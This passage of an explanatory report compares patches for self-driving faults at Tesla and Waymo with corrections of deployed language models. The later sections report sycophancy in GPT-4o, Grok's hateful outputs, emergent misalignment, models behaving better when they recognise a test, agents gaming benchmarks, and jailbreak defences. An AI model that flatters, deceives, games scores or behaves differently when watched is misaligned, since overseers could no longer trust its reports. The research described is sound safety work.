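Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the request about reducing false alarms to 23 September, because Tesla needed more time to compile the supporting documents. Neither the answers nor any NHTSA test of the updated system appears to be public as of late 2026, and no recall over poor visibility has followed.

The answers may never become public in full. Tesla asked NHTSA to keep all of an earlier response in the same investigation confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) also covers data on 22 incidents, and its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) covers data on another eight. NHTSA was therefore looking at more than nine incidents, although some may have turned out to be unrelated.

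Version 15 of Tesla's FSD is supposed to adapt better to bad weather, according to Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*. If that means driving more slowly in fog, it could reduce crashes with every kind of obstacle without relying on the driver to notice an alert. The car would still have to recognise the fog in time, and NHTSA suspects that the existing system does so too late.

If NHTSA meets its 18-month target for engineering analyses, it will finish this one by September 2027.

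## Other narrow fixes that held or failed

On 3 April 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Actually Smart Summon, a feature that brings a parked car to its owner through a phone app. The case partly concerned blocked cameras, and NHTSA closed it about two weeks after stepping up its investigation of FSD in poor visibility. Tesla had sent out six updates, and NHTSA had found few crashes and no injuries. The case is a good argument for narrow fixes, though mainly because a slow car in a car park can do little harm.

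### Six updates for a slow car

Actually Smart Summon drives a car a short distance across a car park or private land while the user holds down a button in the app, and stops the car when the user releases it. When NHTSA opened its investigation in January 2025, it knew of four crashes in which cars using the feature had hit posts or parked vehicles, according to its *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025). The agency had also received 12 complaints about similar crashes with an older version.

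By the end, the agency had counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes. Its closing document, NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), describes the six updates:

| Date | Number of updates | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Two | Better detection of blocked cameras |
| 20 and 30 January 2025 | Two | Fewer missed blockages from snow or condensation |
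| 6 February 2025 | One | Better response to moving gates, using a network that estimates which space around the car is occupied |
| 20 November 2025 | One | Extra object detections from a separate neural network |

The February update followed a crash into a gate arm blocking a garage exit. But a network can estimate occupied space without identifying the object that fills it, so the same change could help with bollards and parked cars. The four camera updates are narrower. NHTSA linked blocked cameras to only two crashes, both in snowy car parks, while the most common obstacles were gates, neighbouring cars and short bollards. In both crashes, the app showed the user the obstructed view, but the user didn't stop the car.

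NHTSA said that a fraction of 1 percent of "millions" of sessions had led to an incident. If there were two million sessions, 159 incidents would be about one in 12,600. But this rate covers the whole period, so it can't show what the updates achieved. NHTSA had asked Tesla for the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each update in its *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025). The closing document gives neither figure, so the updates may have prevented many crashes or almost none.

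NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, but said closing it did not mean that no defect existed. The decision is still reasonable because a car at 5 miles an hour has about half a percent of the kinetic energy it has at 70 and can stop in roughly half a metre. If snow covers its cameras, it can stay where it is, which is much safer in a car park than on a foggy motorway.

### Stop signs, red lights and one junction in Maryland

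FSD's rolling stops should have been even easier to fix, because Tesla had programmed them deliberately. FSD Beta could roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour when it detected no traffic or pedestrians nearby. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars (recall 22V-037) and switched the feature off.

A year later, in February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars (recall 23V-085) because they could go straight on from a turn-only lane, enter a junction on a yellow light without due caution, or pass a stop sign without stopping fully. Tesla had already removed the deliberate rolling stop, so incomplete stops evidently had other causes too. The remedy was again a software update.

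NHTSA opened its next investigation of FSD at junctions, PE25012, on 7 October 2025. It covered about 2.9 million cars and began with 58 incidents that involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) identifies running red lights and entering oncoming lanes as the two main types of violation. It also cites four crash reports, six complaints and one media report about cars that went straight from turn-only lanes or turned from lanes meant for going straight.

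The turn-only-lane failure had therefore either returned or never stopped by 32 months after the recall that named it, so the fix failed the third test. Tesla had replaced much of FSD's hand-written driving code with a trained network, so a rule added in 2023 may no longer have existed in 2025. FSD was also on many more cars, and without the miles driven, these reports can't show whether the failure had become rarer.

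Even running a red light can result from different faults. In some complaints, the car's screen showed the wrong signal, which suggests a perception fault. In at least some of the crashes, the car apparently stopped at the red light and then drove into the junction. Those cars had probably detected the light, so the fault may lie in how the software later interpreted the signal or in its decision to move. Better detection of red lights might fix only the first problem.

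The second problem is also harder for a driver to catch, because someone whose car has stopped correctly has little reason to expect it to move. If it pulls away at two metres per second squared, it covers nine metres in three seconds, which can put it in the path of crossing traffic. NHTSA is therefore examining whether sudden manoeuvres leave even an attentive driver too little time to intervene. The 2023 Autopilot recall, 23V-838, was meant to deal with inattentive drivers, and stricter reminders would do little to help a driver who is already paying attention.

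Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the state police and the Maryland Transportation Authority, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. NHTSA wrote that it "understands that Tesla has since taken action to address the issue at this intersection", but did not describe the action or report any results.

Whether a fix for a single junction is enough depends on the cause. If Tesla's map assigned the wrong traffic light to a lane, correcting the map could solve the problem completely. If the cameras confused two lights because of how the lights were mounted, the same error could happen at other junctions with a similar layout. In its follow-up letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks which map version each car had at the place of the incident and how the software resolves conflicts between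 the map and the cameras. The answers could distinguish between these explanations.

By 3 December 2025, the date of that letter, complaints had risen from 44 to 62, though publicity may have prompted some of them. NHTSA again asked Tesla how much each relevant update had reduced violations or was expected to reduce them. Tesla had released one FSD update in the week the investigation became public, according to Carrier Management, but it is unclear whether the update was meant to address these violations.

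Tesla's reply was due on 19 January 2026. School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* (2026) reported that the deadline had moved to February and that more than 8,000 potential incidents, which were not confirmed violations, were under scrutiny. NHTSA's eight-month target for a preliminary evaluation passed in June 2026, and no closure, upgrade or recall appears to be public as of late 2026.

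In a more recent crash, a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed 82-year-old Stephen Field (Lambert, 2026, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*). Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on, but it is unclear whether the system was FSD or Autopilot. The two junction recalls concerned FSD, so the crash is relevant to them only if it was FSD.

### Waymo and the school buses

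Waymo's cars are a test of a patch without a driver at the wheel, because the company's Level 4 system does all the driving within set areas and nobody in the car has to take over. In autumn 2025, its cars slowed or stopped correctly for school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, but then began driving past them.

Waymo gave an unusually precise diagnosis. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the failure happened like this:

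1. The car stopped, or was stopping, for the school bus.
2. The software wrongly calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. An existing feature, meant to keep such vehicles moving, took precedence over waiting.
4. The car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The feature in the third step had caused no such behaviour until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed a separate part of the software, which predicts what other road users will do. Waymo installed that release widely in mid-September. The first known failure happened on 22 September, and Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October.

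Waymo's fix made its cars prioritise waiting for a stopped school bus over getting out of the way. The company installed it between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The fix addresses the cause of this behaviour, but it is narrow. Waymo described changing the cars' priorities around school buses but did not describe correcting the faulty prediction, so the same error might still affect how a car behaves around a city bus.

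Waymo linked 12 police citations to this fault, but it was probably not the only fault. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reported nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If the first occurred that May, it came three months before the release that Waymo blamed.

#### Austin's count

The Austin, Texas, school district's bus cameras recorded Waymo cars illegally passing its buses 20 times between the start of term in August and early December, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. At least three of these violations came after 17 November (The Washington Times, 2025), so up to 17 came before. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) put the total at 24 by mid-January. That suggests about seven after the fix, though CBS News' *NTSB opens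 investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gave a more cautious figure of at least four.

Seventeen violations in about 13 weeks of term works out to 1.3 a week. Allowing for holidays, there were about five weeks of term between 17 November and mid-January, so four to seven violations works out to between 0.8 and 1.4 a week. The rate may have fallen by around 40 percent or not at all. Waymo told CBS News that it had seen "material improvement", which the lower figure could support. However, the numbers are small, and the cars' mileage in Austin may have changed.

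The district also complained in a letter that five violations had occurred after Waymo's 5 November assurance, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those violations are weaker evidence against the fix, because Waymo took another 12 days to finish installing it.

#### When a person gave the wrong answer

One of the later violations had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The car sent a human remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

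The November fix may have worked here, since the car stopped and waited for a response before driving off. But the violation happened in a way the patch did not address. The remote agent, who was supposed to be an additional safeguard like the driver in a Tesla, overrode a car that was behaving correctly. Better perception could still have helped, because a car that detected the signals with high confidence might not have needed to query the agent.

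Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that the company's cars do better around school buses than human drivers, whom the district had caught more than 10,000 times a year. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of times its cars met a stopped bus.

#### The 2026 recall query

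NHTSA's recall query of November 2026 covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and will also examine what caused the incidents after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents the agency has identified happened after the fix, but it has not published the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

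The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the period after it includes roughly nine months of term. Even if the fix had cut the monthly rate by three-quarters, slightly more than half the incidents would have come afterwards.

However, Waymo's defence makes that explanation less likely. The company said it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If the incidents also stopped then, most of them happened in the four months or so after the fix, and the rate can't have fallen much in that period unless the cars were driving many more miles. In that case, later changes probably did more than the November update. If incidents continued without citations, the lack of citations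 is poor evidence of improvement.

### What made some failures easier to patch

| Case | Change | Follow-up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Summon hitting objects in car parks | Six updates, January to November 2025 | Over four months after the last update | NHTSA closed the case, with no crash rate before and after |
| FSD rolling through stop signs | Tesla switched off the feature in early 2022 | About a year | Incomplete stops reappeared in the 2023 recall |
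| FSD misusing turn-only lanes | Software update after the 2023 recall | 32 months | Same behaviour in the 2025 investigation |
| FSD running red lights in Joppa | Unspecified action at one junction | No published follow-up | Unknown |
| Waymo cars passing school buses | New priority rule, November 2025 | About a year | Violations continued, but Waymo reports no citations since March 2026 |

Smart Summon moves the car slowly over a short distance, among mostly stationary obstacles. Junctions vary far more, because lane markings, signals and other drivers can combine in more ways than a list can cover. School buses seem to fall between the two. The law requires the car to obey a clear signal, but the violations involved a prediction error, a remote agent's mistake and perhaps earlier causes.

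A situation that is easy to stage can also be hard to test thoroughly. Waymo tested its software with Austin's buses in December 2025, but violations continued in January. A trial with a clear view of the bus would check the new priority rule, but it might never lead the car to send a question to a remote agent. To find failures that such a trial misses, testers would need to vary the bus's position, block part of the view and include the staff who answer the cars' questions.

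The effect of Waymo's school bus fix was easier to measure than that of any Tesla fix, because Austin's school district filmed the violations itself. Tesla holds most of the data on its own cars and has asked NHTSA to keep much of it confidential. If the district had relied on Waymo's reports alone, it might have learned later that violations continued after the update.

The consequences of an imperfect fix differ even more. If Smart Summon still fails once in 12,600 sessions, a few cars will have damaged bumpers, but the same failure rate around school buses could put a child in front of a moving car. Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents and said its cars could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus, but the law requires drivers to wait because a child may appear with little warning.

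Where the harm could be serious, a company can also keep its cars out of the situation until it has a fix. In 2026, Waymo's cars could drive into floodwater on faster roads, so the company tightened its weather restrictions while it developed a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). It also restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars could enter closed construction zones, according to NHTSA.

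In the school bus case, Austin's school district had similarly asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, saying its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A pause would have inconvenienced passengers, but it would have worked even if Waymo had misdiagnosed the problem. It would have prevented the 12 January violation, which happened at 7:55 on a school morning.

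## Correcting unwanted behaviour in deployed language models

Developers of language models can often restore an earlier version that didn't have the fault, which is less disruptive than pausing the service. They can also correct the current version, and some corrections affect more of the model's behaviour than others.

### Four ways to correct a released model

A developer can change a chatbot's answers by changing the text it receives or its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

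| Correction | What changes | How far it tends to reach |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Hidden instructions that come before every conversation | The situations the wording covers, though vague wording can spill over into others |
| Return to an earlier version | All the weights at once | Everything the update changed, good or bad, but no older fault |
| Further training on failing cases | The weights, through examples of better behaviour | Anything from those cases to a whole family of failures |
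| New training signal | The scores that steer training | Every behaviour the signal rewards |

A new system prompt is the quickest of the four because it requires no training. An instruction not to flatter users applies to every conversation, but it leaves any tendency to flatter in the weights, so the model may not follow the instruction in situations the wording doesn't mention.

A change to the training signal takes longer but comes closest to a general fix. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. The models first learn from example answers, then write their own, which OpenAI scores with several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves.

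If a user asks about a poor business plan, a candid answer might score 0.7 on the main training signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If user approval counts for 20 percent of the total, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.64 to 0.56. At 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.62 to 0.58. Training would then also favour flattery about poems, medical worries and any other subject where users like to hear it. Further training on business plans might correct only the answers about business plans, whereas lowering the weight of user approval acts on the cause of all these failures.

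### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt as a stopgap to reduce the harm quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed the faulty update without OpenAI having to know what had gone wrong.

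OpenAI named a likely cause on 2 May. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal, which would have tested the explanation.

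OpenAI's tests before the release had missed the problem. Its automated test results looked good overall, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users seemed to like the new version in a trial. However, such trials partly count thumbs-up ratings, so a model trained to earn them will tend to do well even if its answers are no better. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

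After a rollback, a fault introduced by an update can return only if a later update reintroduces it. But OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the restored version may also have been sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI did not report how often either version gave sycophantic answers, so we can't tell from its account whether failures return in the patched situation, which is the third test.

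OpenAI's plans for later models ranged from narrow to general. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process, a patch for the failure it had just seen. It would also let concerns about deception, reliability or personality block a release even when the measurements looked good. That rule could catch a fault nobody has identified yet, if someone notices it and the company listens. The company also planned to revise its training methods and system prompts to steer its models away from sycophancy.

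### Grok's instructions in May 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X when users tag it. On 14 May 2025 it began replying to unrelated posts with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. One user had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player. When people complained, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

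xAI restored the previous system prompt. It said someone had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The cause and the correction matched unusually well, since a few added words had produced the behaviour and xAI could delete them. A week later, The Decoder found Grok answering questions on the topic from mainstream academic sources.

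The bad instruction may have affected more than its intended topic. On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. Grok had reportedly been instructed to distrust "mainstream narratives", and The Decoder suggests that it applied this to the Holocaust as well. xAI did not confirm the connection. If the explanation is right, an instruction about one subject can cause harm in another, and a corrective instruction could have similar side effects.

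Removing an instruction doesn't always restore the old behaviour. In February xAI removed instructions that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from accusations of spreading misinformation. In tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of them, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The company may have used other controls, such as further training.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, review changes to them more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock. These measures were broader than restoring the prompt, because they could catch a bad instruction on any subject.

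### The July failure and its return

Grok failed again within two months. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed the published prompt to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, according to PolitiFact. A few days later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made other antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off on X at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July.

The company's later explanation did not mention that prompt change. A Dutch website, *Groks instructies*, reproduces the statement in full. It blames a software update from about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which added an obsolete set of instructions to the ones Grok already had. xAI's engineers ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time to see which part matters, and identified three lines:

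- Grok should not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering.
- It should reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

The last two sound harmless on their own, but in a thread full of hate speech, a bot that matches the tone and tries to be engaging will produce more of it. None of the three mentions Hitler or Jews, so a patch that blocked those words would have left the cause in place.

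xAI deleted the whole obsolete set and reworked the surrounding software. It then tested the system, partly by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered the failure. That check shows whether the patch works on known cases, but it is not a held-out test. New threads with other targets and other kinds of abuse would have shown more.

The measures xAI promised in May did not prevent the July failure. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders find a bad instruction only if the published text matches what the model receives, and here separate code had added instructions. The faulty update was live for about 16 hours, even though xAI had planned round-the-clock monitoring.

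The "MechaHitler" name soon returned through web searches. xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, which searched the web when a user asked for its surname. The search could find the viral posts about the earlier failure, and Grok 4 then gave the name as its own. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity and to avoid searching in such cases, as the software developer Simon Willison recorded on his blog (Willison, 2025). It later added the words "even when asked" to the instruction.

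This recurrence had a different cause, so it doesn't show that deleting the old instructions had failed. The deletion may have fixed the first cause without addressing the second, as with the remote agent's mistake in Waymo's January violation.

Grok 4 also searched for Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions, although its prompt did not tell it to, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. xAI had no bad instruction to delete, so it added an instruction telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. This may suppress the behaviour without removing the tendency behind it.

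The New York Times tested the effect of such instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions under system prompts from different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the versions up to 11 July had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. A prompt can therefore shift answers on many subjects at once, but unevenly, so a developer can't assume that it has changed the answers on every subject.

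The newspaper also found that on 15 July xAI brought back a prompt line allowing "politically incorrect" answers. xAI may have judged the line safe without the obsolete instructions around it. xAI's published account doesn't show whether it did, because the three lines the company blamed all came from the obsolete set.

### Reversing a broad fault with a little good data

Further training has to change a model's weights, and its examples can cover only a tiny share of what people will ask. Researchers can measure how far the correction spreads beyond those examples.

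In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank.

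To measure the fault, the researchers asked 44 questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. They then trained the insecure-code model again on a small amount of good data:

- After 35 training steps on secure code, about 120 examples, 0.1 percent of answers were still misaligned. These came down to a single ambiguous case.
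- After 35 steps on correct health advice, the figure was 0.5 percent.

The first result is clearer evidence of a general fix, because the 44 questions were not about writing secure code. Almost a quarter of them were about health, so the health data was more closely related to the test.

The correction spread so widely because the failures seem to have had a common cause. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They compared the features before and after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened those that had grown most. One feature, which also responds to text by morally dubious characters, had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the fault in the misaligned models.

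The formula from Chang and colleagues favours a general fix in cases like this. The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o had already learned from its original training text to imitate unpleasant characters. Such a character might produce both bad code and bad advice, so training on either strengthens the character as a whole, and a little good data weakens it again.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. Adjusting a single feature could return misaligned models almost to their normal rate of bad answers, or raise a normal model's rate to as much as 62 percent. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

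There are three reasons for caution about such an easy repair.

Retraining on health advice fixed the broad fault better than it fixed the original one, writing insecure code. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. A developer who tested the model only on the 44 questions could have concluded that it was repaired while it still wrote vulnerable code. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had also not returned to normal levels after 180 steps.

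Later training can also undo a correction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that another team penalised the features behind the fault during training, but on a second pass through the data the model relearned the fault in a way the penalty did not cover. When the relevant direction was removed from the model's internal activity instead, the fault did not return on a second pass.

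The third reason is that Wang and colleagues had created the fault themselves with brief training, so it may have been easier to reverse than one that developed over months. They warn that their results don't mean light training can correct every kind of misalignment. In a separate experiment, models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored zero on the main misalignment test but were more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

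The same work suggests that checking how active a model's features are could reveal trouble earlier. When only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, the most important feature was already more active, although the model still gave no misaligned answers in the test. Such a check might have helped with a release like the GPT-4o update, whose standard tests looked good. But developers, unlike these researchers, usually don't know which fault they are looking for.

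### When a model can recognise the test

A correction can also look more general than it is because the model behaves differently in tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, encountered this problem while trying to reduce "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025).

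Researchers gave two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, a set of written principles against deception and trained them to reason about those principles before acting. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. This suggests that the models had learned more than how to handle the training examples.

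However, after the training the models more often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test. The researchers also found causal evidence that recognising a test makes covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore depend on the models' ability to tell tests from real work.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a trained model acts covertly in 0.2 percent of the tests it recognises and 2 percent of those it doesn't. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate is about 0.4 percent. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate would be 2 percent, five times higher. That could still be a large improvement on the untrained model, but the measured rate would exaggerate the improvement.

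Drivers who learn to nudge the wheel before a Tesla's warning appears pose a similar problem. For a language model, the remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use and to examine the model's behaviour after release. Reuters (2026) reported that OpenAI had another containment failure in September 2026 despite strengthening its controls over the summer, and that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

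### Ten failures and a hidden test

Developers are starting to automate these corrections. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an AI agent that trains a model to avoid specific failures such as sycophancy or political bias. Five months later, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether an automated researcher's corrections carry over to cases it never saw.

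For each of ten failures, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time and compared the scores. The process lasted up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data, and an automated monitor read their code before each attempt.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. The score for one benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

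(score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.88 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect closes 80 percent of the gap. The researchers combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 80, 50 and 20 percent of three gaps gives 43 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 50, and no progress on one benchmark gives zero overall. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing one version of the failure and ignoring the others.

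| Failure | Model corrected | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal) | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
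| Hallucination (claims that a given source doesn't support) | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

These figures are for the benchmarks the agents were optimising, and each is the best of many noisy attempts, so they probably overstate how well the methods work. On the held-out benchmark, which is better evidence, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the uncorrected model. The selected methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. In simulated conversations of up to five turns, the corrected models did better on almost every failure.

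Chen and colleagues found that the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised for a single benchmark. This supports correcting several forms of a failure at once, even when users have reported only one.

Sycophancy was the hardest of the ten behaviours to correct. The benchmarks measured whether a model abandons the truth to agree with a user, which is narrower than the behaviour OpenAI saw in GPT-4o. The test also used a much smaller model. Still, the result gives no reason to think a short round of extra training would have been a good substitute for the rollback.

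The held-out tests showed that a correction for deception reduced other forms of deception, but did not show that it also reduced sycophancy or bias. In a further experiment, the agents improved all ten behaviours together on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but they were optimising for all ten. The check for side effects covered only general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, so it could miss damage to other abilities. It could also miss small losses in those three, because a method failed only if the drop was statistically clear.

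The agents sometimes tried to improve the score without improving the model. The researchers found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others built training data that imitated the benchmark. A human team under pressure to close an incident could accidentally make the second mistake by training on close copies of the cases it later uses to check the fix.

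The model closest to a deployed product in the study was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the automated researcher, training on about 2,400 examples brought that version's scores on the ten failures close to those of the released model. The researchers caution that this does not measure overall alignment, since they corrected and tested only those ten failures.

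## Blocking single jailbreaks and whole classes of them

Someone attempting a jailbreak wants a particular answer and can try another wording as soon as the first one stops working, so a fix has to cover wordings that nobody has tried yet. OpenAI didn't face this problem when it corrected GPT-4o's flattery, because nobody was trying to make the model flatter its users.

### Why a model refuses one wording and accepts another

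In safety training, developers reward a chatbot for refusing examples of harmful requests, rather than giving it a list of banned subjects to check. This makes it more likely to refuse similar requests, but which requests count as similar depends on the features it learned. If most of the examples were blunt questions in English, its refusals may depend partly on bluntness and English, and it may not refuse the same question asked indirectly or in another language. Tesla's automatic braking had a similar gap in handling the sides of trailers.

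Developers also train a model to follow instructions, and Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) points out that a jailbreak can exploit the conflict between this and refusing harmful requests. A model may also understand an oddly worded request without recognising it as forbidden, because its safety training covered a far narrower range of text than the training that taught it to read.

Developers can't make a model refuse every request that looks risky, because harmless requests often look similar. A student and a poisoner may both ask how to purify a chemical. To judge a defence, we need to know how many attacks still succeed, how many harmless requests it blocks, and how much extra computing it requires.

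### Training on the reported jailbreak

When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, blocks it and tests again, according to the system card (a safety report) for its 2026 model GPT-5.6. A developer can train the model to refuse, which adds no computation to later answers, or train a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks harmful ones.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much protection a single report of a jailbreak provides. They trained a classifier on one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods, along with harmless requests. They then tried other harmful requests, using the same methods and altered versions of them. About 12 percent of the attempts still succeeded.

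That success rate may be low enough to stop a casual user but not a persistent one. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would succeed at least once about 72 percent of the time.

Training a classifier only on the reported jailbreak is a scenario-specific patch. With only one example, the classifier can't easily separate the method from incidental details such as subject or phrasing.

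### One report, a thousand variants

Peng and colleagues therefore used a language model to multiply each example. Their method works like this:

1. The developer notices one successful jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises the method and writes up to 1,000 new attempts in the same style, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The developer trains the classifier on these attempts and on harmless requests.
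4. The developer sets the classifier's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless requests as before.

With the full set of variants, the success rate fell from 12 percent to about 1.3 percent. Someone making ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 12 percent of the time, down from 72 percent.

The altered versions served as a held-out test. Averaged over three language models, the number of successful attacks fell by 99.6 percent for the known methods and 93.6 percent for the altered ones. The fix clearly helps beyond the reported cases, but less than it does for them. If 500 attacks of each kind had succeeded before the fix, 2 of the known kind and 32 of the altered kind would still succeed.

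One alternative filter used text patterns that a language model wrote to match the jailbreaks. It worked well against the known methods but lost much more of its effect against the altered ones.

The classifier has eight billion parameters, which makes it about the same size as two of the three models it protected, but it only has to read the request, not write an answer. All the defences that Peng and colleagues compared made the system refuse more harmless requests, though the increase was minimal for the trained classifier. The test may slightly understate that increase, because the harmless requests for training and testing came from the same public collection of conversations.

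The method has two important limits, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge. The developer has to learn about a jailbreak quickly, through monitoring or rewards for people who report one. The developer also has to tolerate a few successful attacks, since it can't respond until one has happened. That may be acceptable if the jailbreak makes a chatbot swear, but not if it makes the chatbot provide instructions for a weapon. Patching likewise suited Tesla's Smart Summon because each failure did little harm.

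### Classifiers trained from written rules

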